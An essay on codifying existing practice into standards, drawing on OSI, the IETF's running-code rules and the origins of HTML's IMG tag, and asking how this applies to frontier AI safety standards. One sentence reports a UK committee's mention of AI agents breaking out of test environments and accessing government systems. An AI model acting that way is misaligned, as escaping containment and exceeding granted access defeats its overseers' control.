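# Writing Existing Practice into Standards: Early HTML and the Question for AI Safety

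## What it means to codify practice

A standard is a published specification or set of requirements meant for repeated use by many parties. Standards set the size of paper, the shape of plug pins and the strength of crash helmets, for example. Codifying practice means writing a standard from what some parties already do, rather than for something that hardly anybody has built yet. The usual example is HTML, the language used to write web pages. In the common account, programmers added features to their browsers first and the standard recorded them afterwards, although the real history is more mixed. Companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing their own safety practices since 2023, and several governments now want standards for AI safety. It is an open question whether those standards should start from what those companies already do, as HTML supposedly started from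 what browser programmers had done.

### Who writes standards

The official definition of a standard is narrow. Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A note to the entry adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This leans towards codifying existing practice, since there must be experience to consolidate. Professional standards writers tend to use the word more loosely. In *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, Carl Cargill, a long-time participant in computing standards, includes everything from the output of formal committees to one company's proprietary format. The looser sense suits AI safety better, because the field relies heavily on company policies and voluntary agreements. Following a standard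 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The formal route runs through national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which are the members of the IEC and the larger International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Together, ISO and the IEC produce most of the world's standards, on subjects that Cargill lists as ranging from animal traps to electrical safety. Under ISO/IEC (1994), a draft from their joint committee on information technology needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted.

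In computing, most specifications now come from consortia, which are less formal bodies that companies set up for a particular purpose. Cargill estimated that more than a hundred new consortia formed each year over two decades. One of them, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a member body founded in 1994 that took over HTML from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF is a different kind of body, in which engineers write the Internet's technical standards and anyone may take part. Its participants treat working implementations, or "running code", as evidence that a specification is sound.

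A de facto standard is a practice that most parties follow although no standards body has adopted it. Sun Microsystems, the company behind the programming language Java, offered Java to two standards bodies in turn in the late 1990s and withdrew it both times. Over those three years, by figures that Cargill heard and himself calls suspect, the Java code in use grew from 5 million lines to more than 500 million. That code was an installed base, meaning existing products and documents that would break without a given feature. Java had become a de facto standard while Sun kept control of it. Cargill cites the researcher Tineke Egyedi's observation that, in the literature, dominant firms in this position have few incentives to submit to formal standardisation, so a failed attempt at a standard can suit some of the people who took part in it.

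### Standards for fitting together and standards for limiting harm

One line of HTML is enough to show what an interoperability standard does:

`Read the <a href="minutes.html">minutes of the meeting</a> first.`

The pieces in angle brackets are tags. The first one opens a link and gives the address it leads to, and `</a>` closes it. A browser, the program that displays web pages, hides the tags and shows a plain sentence in which the words "minutes of the meeting" are a link. Almost any other letter would have worked in place of "a", but the person who writes the page and the company that makes the browser must give the tag the same meaning, even though they have never met.

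An interoperability standard exists to make separately built products work together, so companies have a fair amount of reason to follow it even when nobody enforces it. In Cargill's example, a unique telephone is worthless if it cannot connect to the telephone network. Similarly, if a browser maker interpreted the link tag in some other way, users would complain very quickly. A company can still follow the standard faithfully and then add private extensions that work only in its own product. But breakage is at least visible, and much of the harm from deviating falls on the company that deviates.

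Safety standards are different. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a vocabulary for Americans who take part in international standards work, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and a note in the glossary says this involves balancing several factors, some of them not technical. Weak safety standards are also hard to notice. A crash helmet with too thin a lining fits the head and sells well, and its owner learns of the defect only in a crash. Other products can harm people who never bought them.

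This difference matters when codifying practice. Browser makers get most of the benefit of a standard tag for links just by agreeing on one, so it matters little whether they picked the best tag. An agreement among helmet makers on a lining gives buyers some consistency, but it is not evidence that the lining is thick enough. Many documents contain both kinds of requirement. A plug standard, for example, specifies where the pins go and how well the maker must insulate them. It is therefore often more useful to classify each requirement than the whole document.

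### Writing from practice and writing ahead of it

An anticipatory standard is written before the thing it describes is in general use. Formal standards bodies began writing them in the late 1980s, when computing was changing faster than their committees could follow. According to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, the hope was that such standards would act as "change agents" and guide the market away from a poor de facto standard. *An empirical analysis of development processes for anticipatory standards* (Bagby, Umapathy and Paul, 2005) describes how committees shifted from choosing among existing alternatives to doing a substantial part of the design themselves.

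Cetis' *A new (for me) understanding of standardization* (2013) reflects on InLOC, a project on ways of describing knowledge and skills. Where there is plenty of existing practice, a standards writer can find its best aspects and promote them, knowing that people already work that way and might welcome a single method in place of many. The InLOC team, however, started from more or less a blank sheet, because nobody was yet doing anything closely related.

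Codifying practice rarely means just copying it. If ten firms do the same job in ten ways, the standard's writers must choose one, and the other nine firms may have to change their products. Cargill says that nearly every standard built on compromise has a loser who considers it a failure.

He finds neither method satisfactory. People who write an anticipatory standard cannot be sure that they are solving a real problem or that their technology fits the market. Those who standardise after the fact must either write the installed base's technical mistakes into the standard or break products that rely on them. They can also arrive too late. Around 1993 a group with heavy backing from Sun began to document the programming interface of Microsoft's Windows 3, so that other companies could support it. The standard, ECMA-234, came out in December 1995, when Microsoft was already shipping Windows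 95, and the market ignored it.

Timing therefore matters, but the guidance on it is imprecise. ANSI's *Draft Notional Phases of Standards Readiness*, a discussion paper from the body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, begins with a "premature" phase, in which there are too few parties, or too little consistency in the technology, for anybody to evaluate design and performance. Exploration and planning come next, and drafting starts only after industry has agreed that it needs a standard. Cargill quotes a more pessimistic rule, that a technology should be standardized once people understand it well enough that technical interest is fading, but before political interest has grown so large that the parties have too much at stake to compromise. He adds that such a time rarely if ever exists. The rule leaves no good time to standardize a technology that is both changing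 quickly and politically prominent.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standards body cannot compel anybody to follow its standards. According to training material on world trade law from the Jean Monnet Program, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. A standard gains legal force when a law refers to it. The simplest way is for the law to name the standard and order people to follow it, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. The European Union often does something less direct. Its laws state the aims that a product must meet, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to work out the details in a harmonised standard. A company that follows the harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but must then show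 that it has met the aims. In both systems the legislature leaves much of the detail to the people who wrote the standard, many of whom work for the firms it covers.

Standards also acquire force without such a law. Buyers write them into contracts, and certification schemes test products against them. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through the law of negligence, because courts ask whether a company followed reasonable practice. Reasonable practice is a stricter test than common practice, so a company that did what all its competitors did could still be found negligent. A standard that merely recorded an industry's habits would therefore give it limited protection.

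According to the World Trade Organization's summary, *Technical barriers to trade*, international trade law also strongly encourages members to base their measures on international standards, so a text that one industry drafted can spread through the rules of many countries. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments should also specify products by performance rather than design where appropriate. A performance rule might require a fire door to resist flames for thirty minutes, while a design rule would require a certain thickness of a certain wood. Codifying practice tends to produce design rules, because committees observe how firms currently do the job. If a law then refers to the standard, a firm with a better door may have to wait for the committee to revise the standard.

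### Frontier AI and the demand for standards

Frontier developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with a published framework and found capability thresholds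 in nine.

Governments want standards largely because they doubt that these practices are keeping up. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee judged in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. In October, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. The institute nonetheless proposes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, without seeking to impose requirements.

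AI developers already have a large influence on the texts. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that when President Trump announced the accord in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted a list of principles. Six companies have since agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company sets its own internal standards, so these would become standards in the ordinary sense only if somebody turned them into a common text. Even in the European Union, where the Commission has been able to enforce legal duties on general-purpose AI since August 2026, Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See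 the Choices* that compliance and the meaning of "frontier" still depend partly on the providers' own criteria.

OpenAI favours shared standards and has described them in two rather different ways. *AI progress and recommendations* compares them to building codes and fire standards, which exist to limit harm. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* aims to make safety practices "interoperable" across organisations and jurisdictions. Common methods of testing and reporting would be useful, and the analogy with HTML is fairly close for them, but they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

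One approach to AI safety standards is to start by writing down what developers already do. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes something similar. Companies would first build consensus, through an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, on the early capabilities that warn of more dangerous ones. Formal bodies in the United States, Europe and Britain, or preferably international ones, would then continue the work. The argument for this order is that the companies have the models and the testing experience, and a committee without either would be guessing. The main difficulty is that the practice may not be ready to standardize. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations concedes that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature". A standard written now might spread the companies' best methods, or it might entrench an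 early, inadequate method through wide use and the backing of law. The Internet's engineers faced a version of the same choice in the 1980s and 1990s, and they responded by asking for working code.

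## Running code and the contest between the Internet and OSI

In July 1992 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk at an IETF meeting on the future of the Internet, titled *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992). On one slide he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and said he believed in "rough consensus and running code". IETF participants have used the line as a motto ever since.

In *Running Code* (2021), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry, interprets "rough consensus" to mean that a proposal should make sense to other engineers, regardless of which company its author worked for or how many delegates that company could send. He takes "running code" to mean that the specification should be complete enough for a stranger to build a working product from the text alone, and that this product should work with everybody else's.

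Clark was less confident in the IETF than the slogan suggests. On the same slide, he called a rival project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the "standards elephant of yesterday" and added that today's elephant was in the room, meaning the IETF. He thought the IETF was good at building things that worked but struggled to set a long-term direction.

### OSI and the purchasing mandate

In the 1970s each large computer maker sold its own design for networks. A customer who bought one firm's mainframe generally had to buy that firm's terminals and printers too, often at a premium. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed that ISO write common standards instead. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), the chairman of ISO's committee, Charles Bachman, divided networking into seven layers, from physical cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail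 at the top. Separate groups could then write each layer's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Delegates from ten countries held their first full meeting in 1978, and ISO published the overall model in 1984.

The delegates disagreed about how a network should carry data. Many computer researchers wanted datagrams, where the network forwards each packet separately without first making a connection. Telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, where the network first sets up a path between the two ends, much as it does for a telephone call. The committees included options for both. Huston describes the result at the transport level, which moves data between computers, as two incompatible technologies inside a single standard. Two companies could presumably both follow that standard and still be unable to connect their products.

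Governments backed OSI anyway. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US Defense Department, which had paid for the Internet's protocols, accepted advice in 1985 to move to OSI. In 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990, using a purchasing specification called the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). Russell points out that backing OSI was less foolish than it now looks. The Internet was still a research network, and its managers kept commercial traffic off the government-subsidised backbone until 1992. A business with several makes of computer had few options besides OSI.

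But the Internet's protocols, TCP/IP, already worked. IP addresses and routes packets, and TCP makes sure the data arrives complete and in order. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had paid programmers to build both into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, and customers could get the software for almost nothing. Huston recalls that computer suppliers helped government agencies write boilerplate excuses for why GOSIP, however suitable for others, did not suit them.

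OSI's supporters were losing confidence too. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees still writing OSI standards coordinated their work by e-mail over TCP/IP. The purchasing mandates faded, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard. A few pieces of OSI survived, most notably the format of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

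Clark gave his talk during a quarrel about OSI. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which then had the final say over Internet standards, had just recommended basing the next version of IP on an OSI protocol. Hundreds of engineers protested, and the IETF reorganised itself and the board. Russell calls this a "palace revolt" and treats it as evidence of the engineers' prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, calls Russell's account a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker was then on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's technical work, and thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance against its competitors. In his view, people were angry because the board chose before the community had finished evaluating the options.

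The rules the IAB and IESG issued afterwards fit Crocker's version somewhat better. Their *Internet Standards Process* (1994) gave the IESG final approval of standards and left the IAB to hear appeals. It also stated that the Internet was evolving to support several families of protocols, "especially" OSI, which would be odd if hostility to OSI had been the main cause of the revolt.

### What the IETF's rules required

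The IETF's written rules on implementation were looser than many people believe. The common belief is that nothing becomes an IETF standard until somebody has built it, and Bucknall and colleagues repeat it when they write that the IETF required working implementations to accompany proposals.

An engineer starts by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no formal standing and expires after six months. If the IESG approves the text, it becomes an RFC, or Request for Comments. The numbered RFC series also includes experiments, general information and a few jokes. Only some RFCs are on the IETF's standards track, whose first level is Proposed Standard.

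A Proposed Standard usually needed no code. The IAB's *Internet Standards Process* (1992), published four months before Clark's talk, asked for a stable design that people believed they understood and that the community had reviewed. Experience of building or running the design was "highly desirable", and the board could demand it for anything that affected the core of the Internet. RFC 1602 (1994) and its replacement, RFC 2026 (Bradner 1996, *The Internet Standards Process*), kept this position. HTML 2.0 entered the standards track as a Proposed Standard.

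The requirement for running code came at the second level, Draft Standard. To reach it under the 1994 rules, a specification had to spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard and have two independent implementations that worked together, along with enough successful experience of using them. Bradner made the test stricter by requiring the implementations to come from different code bases, so that two products built on the same program would not count as two. He also applied the test to every option and feature. If only one team had managed to build a feature, the working group would have to remove it or leave the specification at Proposed Standard.

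Requiring two implementations rather than one tests the specification as well as the software. If a sentence in the specification is ambiguous, a single team will guess what it means, and its product will work with itself. A second team with only the text to go on may guess differently, and then the two products will fail to connect.

The top level, Internet Standard, required significant implementation and successful operational experience, after at least four more months. Very few specifications reached it. In 2011, *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410), by Housley, Crocker and Burger, merged the upper two levels into one. An Internet Standard now needed at least two independent implementations that worked together and were already in widespread use. It could not contain unused features that made it much harder to implement. The requirements for a Proposed Standard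 did not change.

The 2011 rules also stopped requiring a formal report on interoperability, since widespread use was proof enough, but they kept the two implementations as a condition for the top level. Huston therefore goes too far when he concludes that the IETF had dropped its formal requirement for running code.

Huston's account of what happened in practice is better supported. In August 2021 he counted 3,806 RFCs at Proposed Standard, 139 still at Draft Standard, a level that had been abolished, and 122 that were Internet Standards or parts of one. By those counts, about 94% of the documents were at the level where code was optional. (Huston gives 79%, but he divides by a total that does not match his other figures.) Bradner had advised implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature and to keep them out of systems where a failure would cause disruption. The industry evidently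 largely ignored this advice, and most authors saw no reason to apply to move their documents to a higher level.

Despite these figures, most Internet standards may have had working code when the IETF published them. Some working groups ask for it on their own initiative. The group responsible for routing between networks, for example, commonly requests implementation reports before it lets a draft advance. But some vendors of the software that looks up Internet names refuse to write any code until the RFC is out, because they are tired of committees adding features. The IETF generally welcomed running code early, but required it only for a promotion for which most specifications were never submitted.

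### What running code can show

Two working implementations are strong evidence that separate products can work together, but much weaker evidence about other qualities, such as security. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the original TCP/IP could not check the sender's address on a packet, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. The protocols had run for years without trouble in ordinary use before November 1988, when a graduate student released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers. In 1992, Clark told the IETF that security was "the problem we love to ignore".

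Working code can also displace a better design. In the mid-1990s the IETF began a standard for letting websites remember their visitors, which online shops need to keep track of a shopper's basket. In *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, Shah and Kesan (2001) describe how the work started from a proposal to keep the stored information for only one browser session. The group later switched to cookies, the method used by the browser company Netscape, largely because cookies worked and were already widely used.

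However, Netscape's design had a loophole that let an advertising company place a cookie through its banner on one site, read it back through its banner on another, and so build a profile of a user's reading. The IETF's standard required browsers to refuse these third-party cookies by default, but in 2001 the latest browsers from Netscape and Microsoft still accepted them. Accepting them reduced users' privacy, but it benefited advertisers and didn't stop the browsers from working, so browser makers lacked the usual pressure to follow an interoperability standard. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the running-code rule to AI safety.

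### When to write the standard

The two-implementations rule specifies what evidence a standard needs, but not when to start writing it. Networking textbooks attribute an argument about timing to Clark. He pictured a graph of activity over time with two large humps, which he called elephants. The first is the burst of research that follows a discovery, and the second is the billions that companies invest in products once they have seen its value. The standard should be written in the dip between them. If a committee starts earlier, it standardises something that people do not yet understand. If it starts later, companies have already built their products in different ways and will ignore the standard. When the dip is short, the committee has too little time to do the work.

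This is close to the rule that Cargill quotes, which also puts the right moment between technical understanding and entrenched interests. Clark did not make this argument in his 1992 slides, but he raised a related worry about ATM, a networking technique that telephone companies favoured. He asked when the standard for local networks would come, and noted that a "mismatch" was possible.

OSI was arguably both too early and too late. When its committees first met in 1978, researchers and telephone engineers were still arguing over datagrams and virtual circuits, but IBM had been selling its own network design since 1974. By the time ISO published the OSI model, ARPA's network had been running on TCP/IP for about a year. There may never have been a long enough lull between research and commercial investment to write the standard.

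The argument is harder to apply in advance, because a committee can see that research is continuing but cannot easily tell whether the remaining results will upset its design. TCP/IP also does not fit the argument neatly. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic design in 1974, in the middle of the research, and its developers kept revising it until 1981. They could do this because only a small community of researchers depended on it.

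### Why OSI failed

People often cite OSI as a warning against anticipatory standards, and some of the evidence supports them. Its committees kept adding options that nobody had tried together, and the resulting complexity made it hard to build interoperable products. A rule like Bradner's would have removed some of these options. It might not have removed the largest one, the choice between virtual circuits and datagrams, because telephone companies could have built two implementations of the first and computer firms two of the second.

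OSI also went beyond written specifications. According to the Computer History Museum, Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers, moved its own network design to OSI's protocols in 1987.

Russell puts more weight on politics. ISO's procedures let any interested party take part, including companies that stood to lose if OSI succeeded. IBM's representatives were skilled at steering disputes between the other delegates in the company's favour. The committees argued over small points of wording, such as "will comply" versus "should comply". Bachman had predicted most of this in 1978, when he doubted that ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten countries could agree on anything in the foreseeable future. Russell concludes that OSI collapsed because it could not reconcile what all these parties wanted.

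TCP/IP's developers had a much easier task. In 1975 Cerf and his colleagues had offered a datagram protocol to the international telephone standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. A demand for proof can evidently protect incumbents as well as users. Cerf then went to work for ARPA, where he and Kahn directed a small group of contractors. Andrew Sullivan, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), says Russell's 2014 book *Open Standards and the Digital Age* argues that OSI's process was in important ways more open than the Internet's, because the Internet's designers had to satisfy only the Defense Department. A review of the book notes the irony of engineers cheering for rough consensus when much of TCP/IP's development had been "somewhat autocratic".

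TCP/IP also had a government mandate. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, and contractors had to switch to stay connected. This mandate succeeded where GOSIP failed, probably because ARPA controlled the network and the replacement software already existed. Under GOSIP, thousands of buyers had to ask for products that were often incomplete or did not work together.

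Price also mattered. Companies had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while TCP/IP came free with Unix. Marc Levilion, an IBM engineer in France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, and asked which one a computing manager would choose. The American government's research budget had paid for TCP/IP's price advantage, so that advantage is weak evidence about whether committees should wait for running code.

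OSI is weaker evidence against anticipatory standards than its reputation suggests. Writing ahead of practice made it slower and more complicated, but the commercial disputes and the free alternative might have made it fail anyway, and we cannot separate these causes from a single case. TCP/IP was also designed on paper before it was in general use. The clearest difference is that a small group could build, use and correct TCP/IP for years before many people depended on it, whereas OSI's committees had to settle disputes between whole industries before they had much practical experience.

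## How Mosaic's image tag became standard HTML

In early 1993 HTML was still the project of a small community. Tim Berners-Lee had designed it in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Browser developers discussed changes to it on a public mailing list called www-talk. A page could link to a picture, but HTML had no tag for displaying one within the text.

Marc Andreessen suggested one on 25 February. (A later history, Addison Wesley Longman's *A history of HTML* (1998), puts this in December 1992, but the archived message bears the February date.) He worked at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, on a team that was writing a browser called Mosaic. Andreessen (1993), in *proposed new tag*, gave this example:

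`<IMG SRC="file://foobar.com/foo/bar/blargh.xbm">`

SRC is an attribute, a named setting inside a tag, and here it gives the address of an image file. The browser fetches the file and draws the picture at that point in the text. The tag has no closing partner, because it has no words to enclose. A writer could also put it inside a link, which turned the picture into a button:

`<A HREF="next.html"><IMG SRC="arrow.xbm"></A>`

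Andreessen let each browser choose which image formats to support. A browser that could not read a file could do "whatever it wants instead", and Mosaic would show a placeholder. He asked for better ideas, but also wrote that Mosaic required the feature and that his team already had it working.

### The alternatives

The replies, all titled *Re: proposed new tag: IMG* (1993), began about two hours later. The first came from Tony Johnson, who was writing a browser called Midas at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. He had already built nearly the same thing under other names:

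`<ICON name="NoEntry" href="http://note/foo/bar/NoEntry.xbm">`

Two teams had independently written the same feature before anybody specified it, and a page written for one browser would have shown no pictures in the other. Johnson did not much mind which names were chosen, as long as everybody used the same ones. His NAME attribute also let a browser keep its own stock of common icons and look one up by name instead of fetching it. A text-only browser could use the name as a hint about what to show. Andreessen thought the idea sounded good and asked which names Midas used, but the tag he described two weeks later had only SRC.

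Johnson was also considering a way to include any kind of document inside another. One version reused the ordinary link tag:

`<A HREF="..." INCLUDE>See photo</A>`

A browser that understood INCLUDE would replace the words "See photo" with the photo. An older browser would ignore the attribute and show a normal link, which the reader could still follow.

Berners-Lee had imagined something similar, in which a figure was a link with a stated relationship to the page (the address is a placeholder that he typed):

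`<a name=fig1 href="fghjkdfghj" REL="EMBED, PRESENT">Figure </a>`

EMBED meant that the browser should put the picture at that point in the text. PRESENT meant that it should do so whenever it displayed the page, without waiting for a click. A browser that supported neither would show the word "Figure" as a link. In a second message, Berners-Lee added that readers might want to choose which figures opened inside the page. He also saw a weakness in his design, because a picture that worked as a button would need one link inside another, which HTML did not allow. IMG handled that case easily.

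The link-based designs relied on a general rule of HTML, that a browser should ignore a tag it does not recognise and show whatever words the tag encloses. IMG encloses nothing, so a browser that ignores it shows nothing. Suppose that a page contains this line:

`Our office is on this map: <IMG SRC="map.gif">`

A reader with a text-only browser would see half a sentence and no sign that anything was missing. Johnson's version would give the same reader a link to the map, which they could at least download.

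Jay Weber of Enterprise Integration Technologies had a different objection. He thought the list should discuss how to embed media in general, since otherwise somebody would propose a separate tag for audio the following week, and a general design should not take much more work. HTML did eventually gain separate tags for audio and video, as O'Reilly's *A Long Digression into How Standards Are Made* points out.

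### Mosaic ships

Berners-Lee was mainly concerned about timing. On 26 February he wrote, "I don't want to change HTML now if I can help it", preferring to wait until the specification had entered the IETF's standards process. Andreessen replied that he absolutely agreed, but that some browsers were about to implement images "somehow, even if it's not standard", and he wanted them to be consistent from the start. His prediction was partly self-fulfilling, since Mosaic was one of those browsers, but it was also correct, since Midas had its own tag and Johnson expected to release it within weeks.

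A day later, Berners-Lee conceded that the next version of HTML should have "something for inclusion", but saw no reason to limit it to images. On 2 March he asked for IMG to become a tag called INCLUDE or EMBED that could refer to any type of document.

Andreessen turned this down on 12 March, when he was close to releasing Mosaic 0.10 with support for two image formats. He argued that a general tag raised "nasty issues" that pictures did not. For example, two documents might embed each other, and the browser would loop forever. He also thought an ordinary link would be enough for pieces of text. Guido van Rossum, the Dutch programmer who created the Python language, answered within hours that a browser only had to keep a list of the documents it was currently embedding and treat a repeat as the author's mistake.

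Van Rossum's answer dealt with the loop, but a general tag would still have been more work than a tag for pictures, and the Mosaic team had a release to finish. Leaving EMBED out of version 0.10 was a defensible engineering decision, but it created a problem because people would write pages with IMG that would outlast that version. NCSA released version 1.0 in April.

The next addition got even less discussion. In May, Andreessen (1993), in *IMG extension for Mosaic 1.1*, announced that Mosaic would support an attribute called ISMAP, which another programmer, Tony Sanders, had devised. It let different parts of one picture lead to different places:

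`<a href="/cgi-bin/imagemap"><img ismap src="icons.gif"></a>`

When the user clicked on the picture, the browser added the position of the click to the link's address. A click on the top left corner requested `/cgi-bin/imagemap?0,0`, and the server looked up which page belonged to that spot. This was useful for maps and diagrams. But a text-only browser had no click position to send, and it could not list the links instead because the destinations were stored on the server. In February, Berners-Lee had raised the possibility of letting an image tag enclose ordinary links, each with its coordinates in the picture. That would have put the destinations in the page itself, but IMG could not enclose anything.

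Andreessen openly called ISMAP "another unplanned change", made without consensus or a place in the specification, and he expected it might make some pages work less well in other browsers. He went ahead because he needed the feature for his own work and it added a lot for little effort. The web also had no graphics language that could have produced the same effect. According to the list's archive index, W3C's *WWW-Talk Apr-Jun 1993 by thread* (1993), Mosaic 1.1 was available before the end of June.

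### The June 1993 draft

The same month, Berners-Lee and Dan Connolly, a software engineer in Texas, submitted a description of HTML to the IETF as an Internet-Draft. Berners-Lee and Connolly (1993), in *Hypertext Markup Language (HTML)*, had to cover features that some browsers supported and others did not, and they gave each feature one of three labels:

| Label | Part of the standard? | What a browser had to do |
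|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Yes | Recognise it |
| Extra | Yes | Nothing; it could safely ignore the feature |
| Obsolete | No | Support it as far as possible, so that old pages still worked |

Features were Mainstream unless the draft stated otherwise. The Obsolete features included some early tags that people had already used to display computer listings in their pages.

The entry for IMG begins "Status: Extra". Bold and italic type had the same label, but the effect of ignoring them was quite different. If a browser ignores a tag for bold type, the reader still gets the words. Berners-Lee and Connolly knew that this did not hold for images, and they advised writers to link to a picture if it was essential and to use IMG if it was decorative. Their own example followed the advice:

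`Warning: <IMG SRC="triangle.gif"> This must be done by a qualified technician.`

The word "Warning" is outside the tag, so every reader sees it, with or without the triangle.

The entry gave IMG the SRC attribute and one for aligning the picture with the text, but none for alternative text, and it did not mention ISMAP. Three months after arguing against a special tag for images, Berners-Lee had put that tag into the specification and his own design, the link relations EMBED and PRESENT, into an appendix marked as not part of the standard. Mosaic's users were presumably already writing pages with IMG, and nobody needed the link relations to read an existing page.

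The draft also shows how hard it is to write practice down accurately. It described HTML in both English and a formal grammar. The English text made SRC mandatory and described the alignment attribute, while the grammar made SRC optional and left alignment out. The IETF's test of two independent implementations is good at finding such inconsistencies. The draft later expired without becoming an RFC.

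### A repair from other browsers

People who used text-only browsers soon noticed the gap in IMG, and the programmers who served them started to fill it. On 21 September 1993 Frans van Hoesel (1993), in *ALT tag used in IMG*, told the list that he wanted to adopt an attribute that "Lou" had suggested to him, most likely Lou Montulli, who wrote the text browser Lynx:

`<img src="some_url" alt="some title">`

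A text browser would show "some title" where it would otherwise have shown the word "[IMAGE]". (O'Reilly's account dates this feature to "many years later", but it came less than seven months after Andreessen's proposal.)

Support for ALT was uneven at first. In October, Dale Dougherty (1993) reported in *ALT attribute & Conformance levels* that Lynx supported ALT and that his online service, GNN, was using it for navigation icons, but that users of three other text browsers had complained. The icons' labels were part of the pictures, so people using text browsers could see the labels only if their browser supported ALT.

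ALT was an improvement, and it came from practice rather than from a committee. But it helped only if the writer remembered to fill it in. In Johnson's and Berners-Lee's designs, the fallback text was part of the link itself, so a writer would naturally have supplied it.

### How HTML 2.0 was compiled

Browser makers kept adding features through 1993 and early 1994. According to *A history of HTML*, Connolly and colleagues then collected the tags in wide use, combined them into a draft, circulated it and worked through the comments. Wilson, in *HTML 2.0*, dates Connolly's first version to April 1994 and a rewrite by Karen Muldrow to July, in time for that summer's IETF meeting in Toronto. A new IETF working group took over the draft.

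The editors set a cut-off date of June 1994, which gave them a fixed target while they wrote. It also spared them from dealing with the tags that Netscape, the company Andreessen co-founded that year, soon began inventing without consulting anybody.

*HyperText Markup Language Specification* (Berners-Lee and Connolly, 1994), the working group's first draft, came out in November 1994 and covered the "legitimate capabilities of HTML in common use" before that date. The editors did not count every common practice as legitimate. For example, writers used an old tag, XMP, to display examples of HTML without the browser acting on them, but its syntax broke the rules of SGML, the international standard for markup languages on which HTML was based. The editors encouraged browser developers to support XMP but discouraged writers from using it.

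The editors also kept a list of proposed features that too few browsers supported. It included tags for underlined text, struck-out text and the defining use of a term, as well as codes for a few special characters. The June 1993 draft had included the tags for underlining and defined terms as Extra features. In compiling HTML 2.0, the editors therefore removed features as well as adding them, and they based many of these decisions on what browser makers had built. They left tables, figures and mathematical formulas for later because these were still under discussion.

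The IETF approved HTML 2.0 as a Proposed Standard in September 1995 and published it in November as RFC 1866. In *Hypertext Markup Language*, Berners-Lee and Connolly (1995) wrote that the specification "roughly corresponds to the capabilities of HTML in common use" before June 1994. This claim was more modest and more accurate than the earlier one, since it added "roughly" and dropped "legitimate". The RFC still left out underlining, strike-through and defined terms, although it noted that browsers had deployed them "to some extent" and might support them. It also did not define the meanings of relationships between links, so EMBED and PRESENT no longer appeared even as examples.

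HTML 2.0 also departed from existing practice by permitting some things that browsers did not do. SGML allows abbreviations, such as an empty pair of angle brackets in place of a full tag. HTML's formal definition made these valid, but few browsers supported them, so the editors had to warn writers against using them. Describing HTML in terms of SGML was partly new design work, since many browsers had never followed SGML closely.

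### What codifying gained and what it kept

IMG was now in a published standard, with ALT and ISMAP among its attributes. Anybody writing a new browser could learn how the tag worked from one document instead of studying Mosaic's behaviour. Pages written since 1993 stayed usable. Wilson reports that most browsers fully supported HTML 2.0 by the time the IETF approved it.

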